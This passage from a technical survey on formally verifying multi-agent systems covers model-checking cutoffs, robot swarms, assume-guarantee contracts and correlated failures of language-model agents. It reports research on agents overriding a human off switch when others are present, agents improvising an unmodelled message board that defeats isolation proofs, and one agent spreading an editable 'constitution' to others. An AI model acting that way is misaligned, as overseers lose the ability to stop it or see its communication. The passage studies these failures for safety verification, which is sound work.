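The file-editing rule shows why such small rings are enough. All positions in a ring are alike, so the verifier can fix one agent and consider only whether the other is the next agent in the ring, the previous one, or neither. A ring of four contains all three cases. To the two agents, any stretch of ring between them, however long, behaves like a single agent that takes the token, holds it for a while and passes it on.

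*Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) extended this to other layouts. For a property about any *k* agents, the cutoff is 2*k* in a ring. It is *k* + 1 in a star, where one central agent is connected to all the others, and in a network where every agent is connected to every other. The star resembles an orchestrator with its workers, except that here the central agent runs the same program as the rest.

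These results can stop holding when the system changes slightly. Namjoshi shows that the problem for rings becomes undecidable again once the token carries a single bit of information. The theorem would therefore not cover a ring of purchasing agents that passed the remaining balance along with the token, although that particular system would be easy to verify by hand. Aminof and colleagues show that letting agents choose where to send the token also makes the general problem undecidable.

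Some systems without tokens have cutoffs too. In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues describe agents that may take certain steps only when at least one other agent is in a suitable state. The cutoff for these systems is the number of states per agent plus two, so it rises with the agent's complexity. For agents with ten states, the cutoff is 12, and verification has to cover teams of up to that size. Counting the agents in each state leaves at most 293,930 cases for a team of 12.

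A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) covers agents arranged in a tree, like an orchestrator whose workers have their own workers. If the number of phases in a run has a fixed limit, checking safety is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. If the depth of the tree is limited instead, the difficulty is related to a family of functions that soon outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials.

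### Robot swarms

Robot swarms fit this theory fairly well because their members are simple and identical and their number varies. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked the alpha algorithm, which is supposed to keep robots together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns around, and one that regains contact turns left or right at random. They checked whether every robot knows it will be connected again and again, forever. In their logic, a robot knows something if it is true in every joint state that the robot can't distinguish from the current one.

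The model places the robots on a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap around. The program tracked one robot in full and recorded which states the other robots occupied, but not how many were in each. This keeps the model the same size however large the swarm is. The model also allows more behavior than a real swarm, so if the property had held in the model, it would have held for real swarms too. The property failed, but this could have been a false alarm. The program then took about nine minutes to establish that three robots was a cutoff. A direct check of three robots took 15 seconds and found that the property fails, so it fails for every larger swarm too.

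Earlier research had shown that three robots can fail: two set off east and stay connected, while the third sets off west and never rejoins them. The cutoff ruled out the possibility that adding robots would solve the problem, which checking sizes one at a time could not have done. A direct check took 197 seconds for five robots and did not finish for seven. However, some swarms have no cutoff, and the search for one may then go on forever.

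Some properties hold only once a swarm is large enough. For these, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, defined an emergence threshold, a swarm size at and above which the property always holds. Their procedure computes a size from which either the property always holds or its negation always does, so a single check at that size shows whether the property emerges. The procedure always finishes for the swarms they define, because adding robots can only add possible behavior. They applied it to the beta algorithm, also on a 5 × 5 grid, and the property that every robot knows the whole swarm will eventually stay connected forever. The computed size was 16 robots. They concluded that the property does not emerge, on the grounds that a model checker "would return false" at that size. They reported no such run, and direct checks of the alpha algorithm had stopped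 finishing at seven robots, so I would trust the alpha result more.

### What a coalition can achieve

So far the properties have concerned what can happen. With collusion, a verifier may also want to know what some agents can bring about. For example, can sellers A, B and C keep the price above 15 whatever D does? Alternating-time temporal logic, a language for such questions, expresses this as

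⟨⟨A, B, C⟩⟩ G (price > 15),

where the double brackets mean "these agents have a joint strategy that ensures" and G means "always".

If the sellers could see the whole joint state, the verifier could work backwards from the states they want to avoid and choose their moves in each joint state separately. Real agents see only part of it, and an agent has to act the same way in all situations that look the same to it. A move that works in one of these situations may fail in another, so the verifier can't choose moves state by state and may have to test whole strategies. Suppose each of the three sellers can distinguish ten situations and has two possible actions in each. Each seller then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations for the three of them. Testing one combination can require a search of the joint states.

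Memory makes checking harder, because a strategy can then depend on everything an agent has seen so far. Mikulski and colleagues report that the difficulty of such questions under partial information ranges from Δ₂ᵖ-complete to undecidable. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even this lower end is measured against the size of the joint graph, which already grows rapidly as agents are added. In their own election example, they asked whether a voter, acting alone, could make sure that the coercer never punished them unless they had voted for candidate 1. The answer was yes for up to four voters, but beyond that the direct check was too slow.

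### What carries over to language-model agents

The state of a language-model agent includes its context, the text it is currently working from. A context of only 1,000 tokens (word fragments) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. This number is finite, so theorems about finite systems apply in principle, but no program could search that many states.

Counting how many agents are in each state helps little, even if every agent runs on the same model. Copies with different contexts can respond differently to the same message, so a verifier can't treat them as interchangeable. It could make them formally interchangeable by including the context in each agent's state, but then two agents would almost never be in the same state. Even then, the saving for ten agents would be at most a factor of 3.6 million. Anthropic's agents often made similar choices, but a proof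 by counting needs exact symmetry.

The cutoffs for token rings don't apply either, because the messages between language-model agents carry a lot of information. The agents' outputs also involve chance. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, adapts counting to agents that act with known probabilities, but the problem is undecidable in general, so the procedure does not always give an answer.

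Developers can usually check only the finite workflow around the model: which agent may act next, which tools it may call, and which approvals it needs. The properties that Allegrini and colleagues wrote in temporal logic concern this kind of workflow. To check such properties, the verifier can replace the language model with a component that may return any permitted result, such as "approve", "reject" or "call the payment tool". If no sequence of results exceeds the budget, the system will stay within it whatever the model writes, as long as the surrounding software enforces the workflow.

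Assuming that a component may return anything works better for proving safety than for proving liveness. Such a component may keep asking for revisions forever, so the verifier can't prove that the user eventually gets a response unless the workflow limits the number of revisions. The check also can't cover properties that depend on what the text means. For example, it can't show whether the agents in the hidden profile task share their decisive facts, because the workflow is the same either way.

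The workflow model also contains only the channels someone put into it. A model of the intended workflow in OpenAI's tests would have left out the improvised message board, so a proof based on that model would have wrongly shown that the agents were isolated.

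## When do guarantees about each agent add up to a guarantee about the whole?

Guarantees about separate agents add up to a guarantee about the whole when every assumption behind them is guaranteed by some part of the system. Compositional reasoning derives a property of the whole from properties proved of its parts, and its main advantage is that it can avoid state explosion. If a verifier can check agents one at a time, it has to cover only 100 states for ten agents with ten states each, instead of ten billion combined states. But an agent's behavior usually depends on what the others do, so a useful guarantee about one agent has to include an assumption about the rest.

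### The basic rule

A contract states what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) introduced an early form of contract for processes that communicate only through messages, specifying each process by a pair of assertions. Cliff Jones developed a version for programs that share memory in 1983, and Amir Pnueli adapted the idea to temporal logic in 1985.

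The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that component M guarantees property P whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption A. If M needs no assumption, A is simply "true". The basic rule combines two such statements:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩,

where M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. The proof is short:

1. Take any trace that M₁ and M₂ can produce together.
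2. M₂ guarantees A in any surroundings, including those that M₁ provides, so A holds in this trace.
3. M₁ is therefore running in surroundings that satisfy A, so P holds too.
4. The trace was arbitrary, so P holds in all of them.

Steps 2 and 3 rely on the model including every way the components can affect each other, so a hidden channel like the message board in OpenAI's tests would undermine this proof too.

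Quotas are the simplest way to apply this to the four purchasing agents and their budget of 100. If each agent guarantees to spend at most 25, without assuming anything about the others, the total cannot exceed 100. But an agent can't use what another leaves unspent. Each purchase in the running example costs 40, so quotas of 25 would block all four, although the budget could cover two.

The agents' original rule, to spend no more than the balance they read, is more flexible, but it protects the budget only on the assumption that nobody else pays between an agent's reading and its payment. In the trace where the team overspent, A's payment at step 5 broke this assumption for B, C and D, two steps before the total passed 100. Nothing in the system guaranteed the assumption, but a lock that admits one agent at a time does. The basic rule then applies, with the agents as M₁ and the lock as M₂.

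### When each agent relies on the other

The basic rule needs a component that makes no assumptions, but in many teams every agent depends on the others. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport address this case in *Composing Specifications* (1993). The difficulty, they explain, is that a component has to behave correctly only if its environment does, and each component is part of the others' environment.

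Suppose that only A and B share the budget, and each promises to spend at most 50 as long as the other does. If this promise is a plain "if B stays within 50, so does A", then a run in which both spend 80 breaks neither promise, because neither assumption holds. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), replaced the plain implication, which they had used themselves in earlier work, with a stronger condition: the guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. Misra and Chandy's method already had a similar delay. With this condition, induction over time shows that neither agent ever exceeds 50:

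1. At the start nobody has spent anything, so both are within their limits.
2. Suppose both are within their limits through step *k*. A's assumption has held through step *k*, so A must stay within its limit through step *k* + 1. The same goes for B.
3. Both are therefore within their limits at every step.

The argument works for safety properties because, if either agent ever overspent, there would be a first time it happened. Step 2 rules that out, even if both agents try to overspend at the same moment.

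Each agent must also be able to keep its guarantee by itself. An agent can't guarantee that the total stays within 100 if another agent can pay at the same time. If 60 has already been spent and A and B each pay 40, either payment alone would stay within the limit, but together they bring the total to 140. Neither agent could have prevented this without knowing what the other was about to do.

Circular reasoning of this kind fails for liveness. Suppose A promises to send a message eventually if B does, and B promises the same about A. If both stay silent forever, both have kept their promises. Induction works for safety because nothing bad has happened at the beginning of a run, but it can't start for liveness because the promised event hasn't happened yet either. Adding a deadline doesn't solve this. If each agent promises to send within ten minutes of hearing from the other, the promises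 are safety properties and the circular argument is valid, but it proves only that every message gets a prompt answer, which is also true when there are no messages. To guarantee that any message is sent, one of the agents has to send first without waiting for the other.

Better rules can handle some liveness properties, and Yih-Kuen Tsay extended the method to assumptions that include them. But a sound rule, one that never proves anything false, can still be unable to prove some true statements. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several rules in successful use have this weakness. The true statements they can't prove are typically about liveness, and the counterexamples are simple. A failed compositional proof is therefore not evidence that the system is faulty.

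### Who finds the assumptions?

When developers split a system into parts, they usually leave the assumptions implicit, as *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* points out. Someone has to write them down before a proof can begin. A good assumption is hard to find because it must be restrictive enough for M₁ to guarantee P under it, but permissive enough for M₂ to satisfy it.

In 2003, Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu automated the search for finite-state systems. Their method combines a model checker with an algorithm that learns a small state machine describing what M₁'s surroundings may do. It repeats the following steps:

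1. The learner proposes an assumption A.
2. The checker tests whether M₁ guarantees P under A. If not, A permits too much, and the learner uses the counterexample to tighten it.
3. If M₁ passes, the checker tests whether M₂ satisfies A. If it does, the basic rule completes the proof.
4. If M₂ violates A, the checker replays the offending sequence of actions against M₁. If P fails, the system has a real fault. If P survives, A was too strict, and the learner loosens it.

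The search always ends because finite-state components have a weakest assumption, and the learner's proposals grow towards it but never exceed its size. This weakest assumption permits exactly the environments in which M₁ satisfies P.

A learning procedure that is sure to end may still save no effort, because a learned assumption helps only if it is much simpler than the component it replaces. In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2006), Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke tested whether such procedures save effort. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of splitting each system in two, using two verification tools, and then enlarged the systems by adding more copies of the repeated parts. The split check could handle a larger system than an ordinary check of the whole in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. Because they had tried every two-way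 split, a poor choice of split could not explain the result.

### What splitting has saved since

Later studies report larger gains, mostly with hand-written assumptions. Mikulski and colleagues used such an assumption to check a single voter's strategy in their election model. They replaced everything around the voter with a simplified coercer who waits only for that voter's report and may react to it in any way, regardless of the other voters. A strategy that succeeds against this less predictable coercer also succeeds against the original.

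| Voters | States, whole system | States, with assumption | Time, whole system | Time, with assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,200 | 1,127 | 0.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | 279,000 | 7,889 | 30 s | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 6.43 million | 55,200 | over 2 hours | 8 s |
| 6 | not built in 2 hours | 386,000 | over 2 hours | 135 s |

Each added voter now multiplies the number of states by 7 instead of about 23. The growth is still exponential, so the assumption only makes somewhat larger elections feasible. Their rule also covers coalitions, but only for goals that divide into one goal per member. If each member can reach its own goal against its simplified surroundings, the coalition can reach all the goals together. A goal that members can reach only by coordinating their moves does not divide this way.

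A standard way to prove that a protocol is safe for any number of machines is to find an inductive invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible action, and implies the safety property. Finding one for a whole system is hard because it has to stay true after every action of every component. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) split the protocol into components, find an invariant for each, and combine them.

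Dardik and Kang's first case is two-phase commit, in which several databases must all either carry out a transaction or abandon it. Each database reports when it is ready, and a manager tells them all to commit if every one is ready, or to abort otherwise. Dardik and Kang chained three contracts together by applying the basic rule twice, with no circularity. The manager guarantees that it sends only consistent decisions. If it does, the network guarantees that only consistent decisions arrive. If only consistent decisions arrive, the databases guarantee that no two of them disagree.

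An automatic tool took 34.82 seconds for the whole protocol and 30.43 seconds for the slowest of the three parts, so running the parts in parallel saved only about 13%. The three parts took 52 seconds in total, so splitting the protocol would have been slower on a single processor.

The second case, a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent, gives better evidence for splitting. The tool failed on the whole protocol and on two of its three parts, but it solved the third part in about 20 seconds. Dardik and Kang wrote the missing invariants by hand, including one for the whole protocol for comparison. The proof for the whole protocol took 1,686 steps, while the three separate proofs took 372 in total. The difference is large, though some of it may reflect how they happened to write the invariants. In both cases they also chose the split and wrote the linking assumptions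 themselves, and the reported times exclude that work.

### Contracts with degrees of success

The contracts so far are either kept or broken. Agents often have to trade one goal against another, and Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, let a requirement take values between 0 and 1. In their example two vehicles carry goods to a construction site and a third provides a video feed. The team's score is

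⅙ (vehicle 1) + ⅙ (vehicle 2) + ⅙ (vehicle 3) + ½ (shared task).

The shared task requires the third vehicle and at least one carrier to respond to every call from the site. A carrier scores lower if it travels in bad weather, and it scores 0 if it doesn't regularly spend two consecutive time steps at the base. If calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible team score is ⅚. The team can reach it if both carriers travel in bad weather and score ½ each, or if one answers every call and scores 0 while the other stays at the base and scores 1.

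Either solution is fine, but the carriers have to choose the same one. The contract therefore lists the allowed divisions of the score and, for each achievable team score, what every agent assumes and guarantees. Dewes and Dimitrova proved that a team that satisfies such a contract does as well as its circumstances permit, and that every team that does this well satisfies some contract. The contract in the second proof prescribes each agent's exact program, so the proof shows that a contract always exists, but not that a simple one does.

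They timed three kinds of check on six small systems, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| System | Agents | Whole system | With contract | Recheck after a local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | over 30 min | 329 s | 24 s |
| Shared tasks | 4 | 34 s | 50 s | 4 s |
| Shared tasks, larger | 6 | 289 s | 156 s | 13 s |
| Helper robots | 3 | 1.3 s | 1.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Helper robots, larger | 5 | 9.1 s | 15.7 s | 3.1 s |
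| Synchronized response | 3 | over 30 min | 439 s | 10 s |

The contract made the first check faster in three systems and slower in the other three. The three that got faster were the hardest to check whole, which is where the time saved matters most. The stronger argument for contracts is in the last column. When a developer changes one agent, the verifier can check the new version against the existing contract without rechecking the other agents, and in all six systems this was faster than checking the whole. For a team whose agents change often, that could matter more than the time the first check takes.

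### Constraints that don't separate

Some requirements can't be fully divided among the agents. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an exact condition for agents that estimate probabilities. In one example, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest US AI startup to go public in 2026 would come from a particular sector: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. The four sectors cover every possibility, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. Each answer was coherent by itself, because any number from 0 to 1 is a possible probability for a single event.

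Let *Cᵢ* be the set of answers that are coherent for component *i* alone, and let *C* be the set of combined answers that are coherent for the whole. Suppose each question belongs to one component and the system simply copies that component's answer. Kotawala's theorem states that local coherence guarantees global coherence exactly when

*C* = *C*₁ × *C*₂ × … × *Cₖ*,

where the right-hand side is the set of all combinations of locally coherent answers. In that case the joint constraint is said to factorize. If the two sets are equal, any combination of coherent answers is coherent. If *C* is smaller, some combination lies outside it, and the components can produce that combination while each remains coherent.

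The theorem is close to a restatement of what it means to be coherent, but the same reasoning explains why the shared budget is a problem. The rule *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ ≤ 100 does not factorize, because how much one agent may spend depends on what the others spend. Quotas replace it with a stricter rule that does factorize. For *n* agents, equal quotas permit a fraction *n*!/*nⁿ* of the spending combinations that the budget permits, measured by volume, and no other fixed quotas permit more. The fraction is 50% for two agents, about 9% for four and 0.04% for ten. Quotas therefore become much more restrictive as the team grows, at least if the agents' needs are hard to predict. If every agent always needs about the same amount, quotas waste little of the budget.

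To see how often incoherence arises in practice, Kotawala had four language models answer sets of logically related questions. Kotawala first adjusted each model's answers to be coherent across the whole set, then picked one model's answer at random for each question. Any incoherence therefore came from mixing the models. Across 1,876 such mixtures, incoherence appeared in 94% of those whose answers had to add up to 1, 66% of those with a statement and its negation, 43% of those with an "or" and 33% of those with an "and".

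These percentages count any measurable incoherence. With a panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the mixtures that had to add up to 1 were incoherent, but the average distance from the nearest coherent answer fell from 0.118 to 0.072. In the startup example that distance was 0.749. Differences between the models are only part of the cause, since 22% to 60% of the average distance remained when Kotawala mixed separate runs of a single model.

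The repair is simple for a program given all the answers and the constraint. In the startup example, it subtracts 0.375 from each of the four probabilities, which brings the total from 2.50 down to 1. Telling the specialists about the constraint and showing them one another's estimates worked less well. On 20 sets of questions where the answers had to add up to 1, it reduced the average distance from 0.519 to 0.298 and left every set incoherent. The program had an advantage in this comparison because Kotawala gave it the constraint in exact form. When a constraint is only implied by a conversation between agents, someone has to find it before a program can apply it.

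### Agents that accept shutdown only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether a team of corrigible agents is also corrigible. In their model, each agent can act at once and override the off switch, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. An agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

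A single agent has a reason to wait if it isn't sure that its action is a good idea, since the person can stop it from doing harm. But people sometimes make mistakes, so waiting also has a cost. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of acting follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the person's decisions are. The agent is then corrigible exactly when

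|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*.

With *σ* = *β* = 1, it waits when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to act or switch itself off without asking.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the advertising money 40/60, and the joint value is the average of their values, weighted by their shares of the money. The table shows what each agent expects from every combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first.

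| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), and the same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 is off, so each is corrigible alone. But if both are waiting, agent 1 does better by acting (0.41 instead of 0.39), because otherwise the manager might run only agent 2's campaign. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also prefers to act (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both acting is the only pair of definite choices in which neither agent would gain by switching alone, although both expected more from waiting together.

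In contract terms, each agent was guaranteed to wait under the assumption that the other was switched off. Testing one agent in isolation automatically makes this assumption, which is false in a team.

Agrawal and colleagues also found a case in which corrigibility does carry over. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, the other agent's contribution adds the same amount to all three of an agent's options and so doesn't affect the comparison between them. An agent that waits when alone therefore also waits when others are present, for any number of agents. This is similar to a constraint that factorizes. But the result can fail if acting together brings even a small bonus. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, this agent's own action adds 0.55, which is above the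 threshold of 0.5, so it stops waiting.

The advertising example depends on narrow margins, since each agent alone prefers waiting by only about 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues report that the failure also appears with many other ways of combining the two values, and they call it the norm. But their agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate, and communication might let them agree to wait. More importantly, the agents are corrigible only because waiting benefits them. An agent that couldn't override the switch would remain under control whatever it expected the others to do, just as a quota holds without assumptions.

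An earlier version of the paper has an example with wider margins. Two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat, and each can act or wait for its government. If both wait, each side gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues point out that mutual waiting and mutual action are both stable, because each system prefers to do what it expects the other to do. This reasoning is circular again, but the systems choose once and simultaneously, so there is no earlier step from which to start an induction.

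## Do those guarantees hold when the agents are language models?

Guarantees for language-model agents can be as strict as those for ordinary programs if they cover only the software around the model. For the model's output, the best available guarantee is an estimate of how often the agent meets its contract. These estimates are hard to combine because agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, so a developer can't simply multiply their success rates.

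### Proving the program around the model

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prove that teams built with their method never get stuck, whatever permitted outputs the language models return. A developer using their open-source system, ZipperGen, writes one protocol for the whole team. The protocol language builds on message sequence charts, a telecommunications standard for diagrams that show each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow. Each call to a language model, a tool or a person is a single step with typed inputs and outputs, and the proof does not depend on what happens inside it.

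ZipperGen then derives a local program for each agent from the protocol. In one example, a planner drafts a plan and decides whether a person should review it. Either way, an executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator combines the result with the critique, if there is one. If the planner asked for a review but the executor finished first, an orchestrator that handled messages in order of arrival would process the result too early, and the run could no longer finish as the protocol requires. ZipperGen therefore adds a message in which the planner tells the orchestrator that a review is under way, so the orchestrator waits for the critique. Whenever an agent makes a choice, it informs every other agent involved in any of the possible branches.

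Bollig and colleagues proved that the local programs together produce exactly the runs that the protocol allows, apart from the added messages. They also proved that the programs can't deadlock, because the agents can complete any run they have begun. They checked both proofs in Lean, which verifies every step by computer. The proofs cover every well-typed protocol in the protocol language, so nobody has to search each team's joint states. The total size of the local programs grows at most in proportion to the length of the protocol times the number of agents, so the method avoids state explosion.

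The proofs assume that every model call returns and every loop ends. They do not cover whether a plan is sensible, a tool's answer is right or the task succeeds. In a small experiment, Bollig and colleagues asked several models to write protocols that divided a calculation among three calculator agents. If the calculation involved dividing by zero, the final answer had to be 0. All ten of GPT-4.1's protocols passed the checks at the first attempt and ran to the end, but four gave the wrong answer. Those four set the result of the division to 0 instead of the final answer, so they returned −10. Three weaker models never produced a valid protocol, and ZipperGen rejected their attempts before running anything.

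*AgentVerify* (2026) also treats the model as a source of arbitrary outputs, and places it inside a state machine with about 120 states. It supplies 23 rule templates in temporal logic, such as "a high-risk tool call needs a person's approval first". Although *AgentVerify* describes its method as model checking, the component that performed best in its tests examines the trace of a finished run, so it proves nothing about other runs.

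The tests used 15 synthetic scenarios with a single agent. The trace check was 86.7% accurate, compared with 80.0% for simple conditions checked before and after each action. That difference amounts to about one scenario and was not statistically significant. A monitor that worked during the run scored only 6.7%, mainly because many violations were spread over more steps than it tracked. A variant that used assume-guarantee reasoning, with the agent divided by hand into four components, did significantly worse than the trace check.

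Both methods depend on someone writing the right rules. One template in *AgentVerify* forbids sending an email after deleting something, yet in one test scenario the user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary. Another template forbids deceptive answers, but temporal logic can't determine whether an answer is deceptive. Some other component has to label the answer first, and the check relies on that label being correct.

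*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. It considers specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8% to 34.2% of ordinary-language descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language. The review rated *AgentVerify* at high risk of bias and gave the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the nine main claims it assessed.

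### Contracts with probabilities

A proof that assumes an agent may output anything can't show that a refund follows company policy. For requirements like this, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts that an agent must keep only with a certain probability. A contract lists preconditions for starting a session, rules for the agent's states and actions, and steps for recovering from a violation. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as a spending limit, but it may briefly break a soft one, such as keeping a professional tone.

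An agent (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies its contract if two conditions hold for sessions that meet the preconditions:

1. With probability at least *p*, the agent keeps every hard rule at every step.
2. With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − *δ*, that share is back to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps.

With *p* = 0.95, *δ* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, the agent breaks no hard rules in at least 95% of sessions. In at least 95% of sessions, it also recovers within three steps whenever it follows fewer than 90% of its soft rules.

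Allowing agents to recover from violations makes a large difference in long sessions. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. If it recovers from 95% of its violations, the chance that any goes uncorrected is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5%. Recovery doesn't help with hard rules, because a single violation breaks the contract.

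Suppose agent A hands its work to agent B. Bhardwaj proves that their contracts combine if four conditions hold:

1. B accepts the type of output that A produces.
2. A's guarantee and the rules for the handoff together imply B's preconditions.
3. B's rules forbid nothing that A's rules allow.
4. If A has to recover from a violation, B's preconditions still hold afterwards.

The second condition is the basic assume-guarantee rule. The third is surprisingly strict. A team in which A may make payments and B may only review them violates it, even though separating these duties is a common safeguard. The theorem doesn't cover such a team, but the team may still be safe because the four conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

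Combining the probabilities requires a fifth condition, conditional independence: once B has received a proper handoff, its chance of success must not depend on whether A kept its contract. If *pₕ* is the probability of a proper handoff, then

*p*(chain) ≥ *p*(A) × *pₕ* × *p*(B).

If five agents each succeed with probability 0.95 and four handoffs each succeed with probability 0.98, the bound is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.714. Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models, but only with single agents, so the fifth condition remained untested.

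Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, avoid this condition. They propose three layers of checks, each of which works with information that is not available earlier. Their example is a service robot whose caregiver asks it to visit three rooms. The user layer compares the robot's plan with the request and the applicable policies before the robot observes its surroundings. The operational layer decides whether the robot may act in the current situation, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is taking place. The functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, and the probability that all three hold is

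*p*(user) × *p*(operational, given user) × *p*(functional, given both).

This formula is always valid, because the later factors account for any dependence on the earlier ones. But someone has to measure those conditional probabilities, and this position paper gives only illustrative values.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is "restricted to single-agent architectures by construction". The user layer checks whether a person has the authority to give an instruction, but nothing certifies the content of messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person, which might have caught the editable "constitution" that one agent in *Agents of Chaos* passed on to others. They also note that correlated failures between agents would affect the probabilities, and they leave the multi-agent case open.

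### Do copies of a model fail together?

In another protocol by Bollig and colleagues, two language-model agents assess a patient's notes, then exchange verdicts until they agree or run out of rounds. The protocol guarantees that each agent makes its first assessment without seeing the other's reasoning. But if both use the same model, they may still misread the notes in the same way, agree at once and return the wrong diagnosis.

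*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measures how often two agents fail together. The main experiment had 18,000 missions in retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or screening a customer against a watchlist. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another, and an ordinary program checked whether each agent had kept its hard rules. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran on the same model, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company, or on Gemma 3 12B from another company. Each pairing of models completed 6,000 missions. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

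| | Same model | Other model, same company | Other model, other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail, if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, measured | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Overlap | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.5% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The overlap is the number of missions where both agents failed, as a share of those where at least one did. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of these. The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails, divided by its odds of failing when the first succeeds. It would be 1 if their failures were independent.

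Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association significantly, although it remained strong. Changing the company as well had no consistent further effect, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses. Ministral's high failure rate makes shared failures look more common with a second company when they are measured by overlap. Unlike the odds ratio, the overlap has a ceiling when the two agents' failure rates differ. If one agent fails on 39.3% of missions and the other on 50.8%, the overlap can't exceed 77%, even if the second fails every time the first does.

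A weaker association does not necessarily make a model a better backup. Based on the counts, Ministral failed on 97% of the missions on which its partner failed, compared with 92% for the second copy of Mistral Small and 87% for Gemma. By this measure, Ministral, the weaker model from the same company, would have been a worse backup than an exact copy.

In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second's. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still had an overlap of 83% to 85%, so passing on mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Task difficulty may also contribute, since even unrelated models will fail together on missions that are hard for all of them. The cause doesn't change the joint failure rate, but it does affect the remedy, because changing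 the model won't help with a task that every available model gets wrong.

An exploratory run with a stronger model suggests that the problem isn't limited to weak models. Grok 4.5, working as the first agent, failed on 33 of 1,901 missions (1.7%). The second agent, still Mistral Small, failed on all 33 of these, but on only 5.9% of missions overall. If the failures were independent, both agents would have failed on about two missions. Because the first agent handed off to the second, Grok's mistakes may have caused Mistral's, but multiplying the agents' individual rates would give the wrong figure either way.

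### Chains and backups

Suppose each of two agents fails on 10% of missions, and *j* is the share of missions on which both fail. At least one of them then fails on 0.2 − *j* of the missions. If the overlap is 90%, then

*j* = 0.9 × (0.2 − *j*), so *j* = 0.18/1.9 ≈ 0.095.

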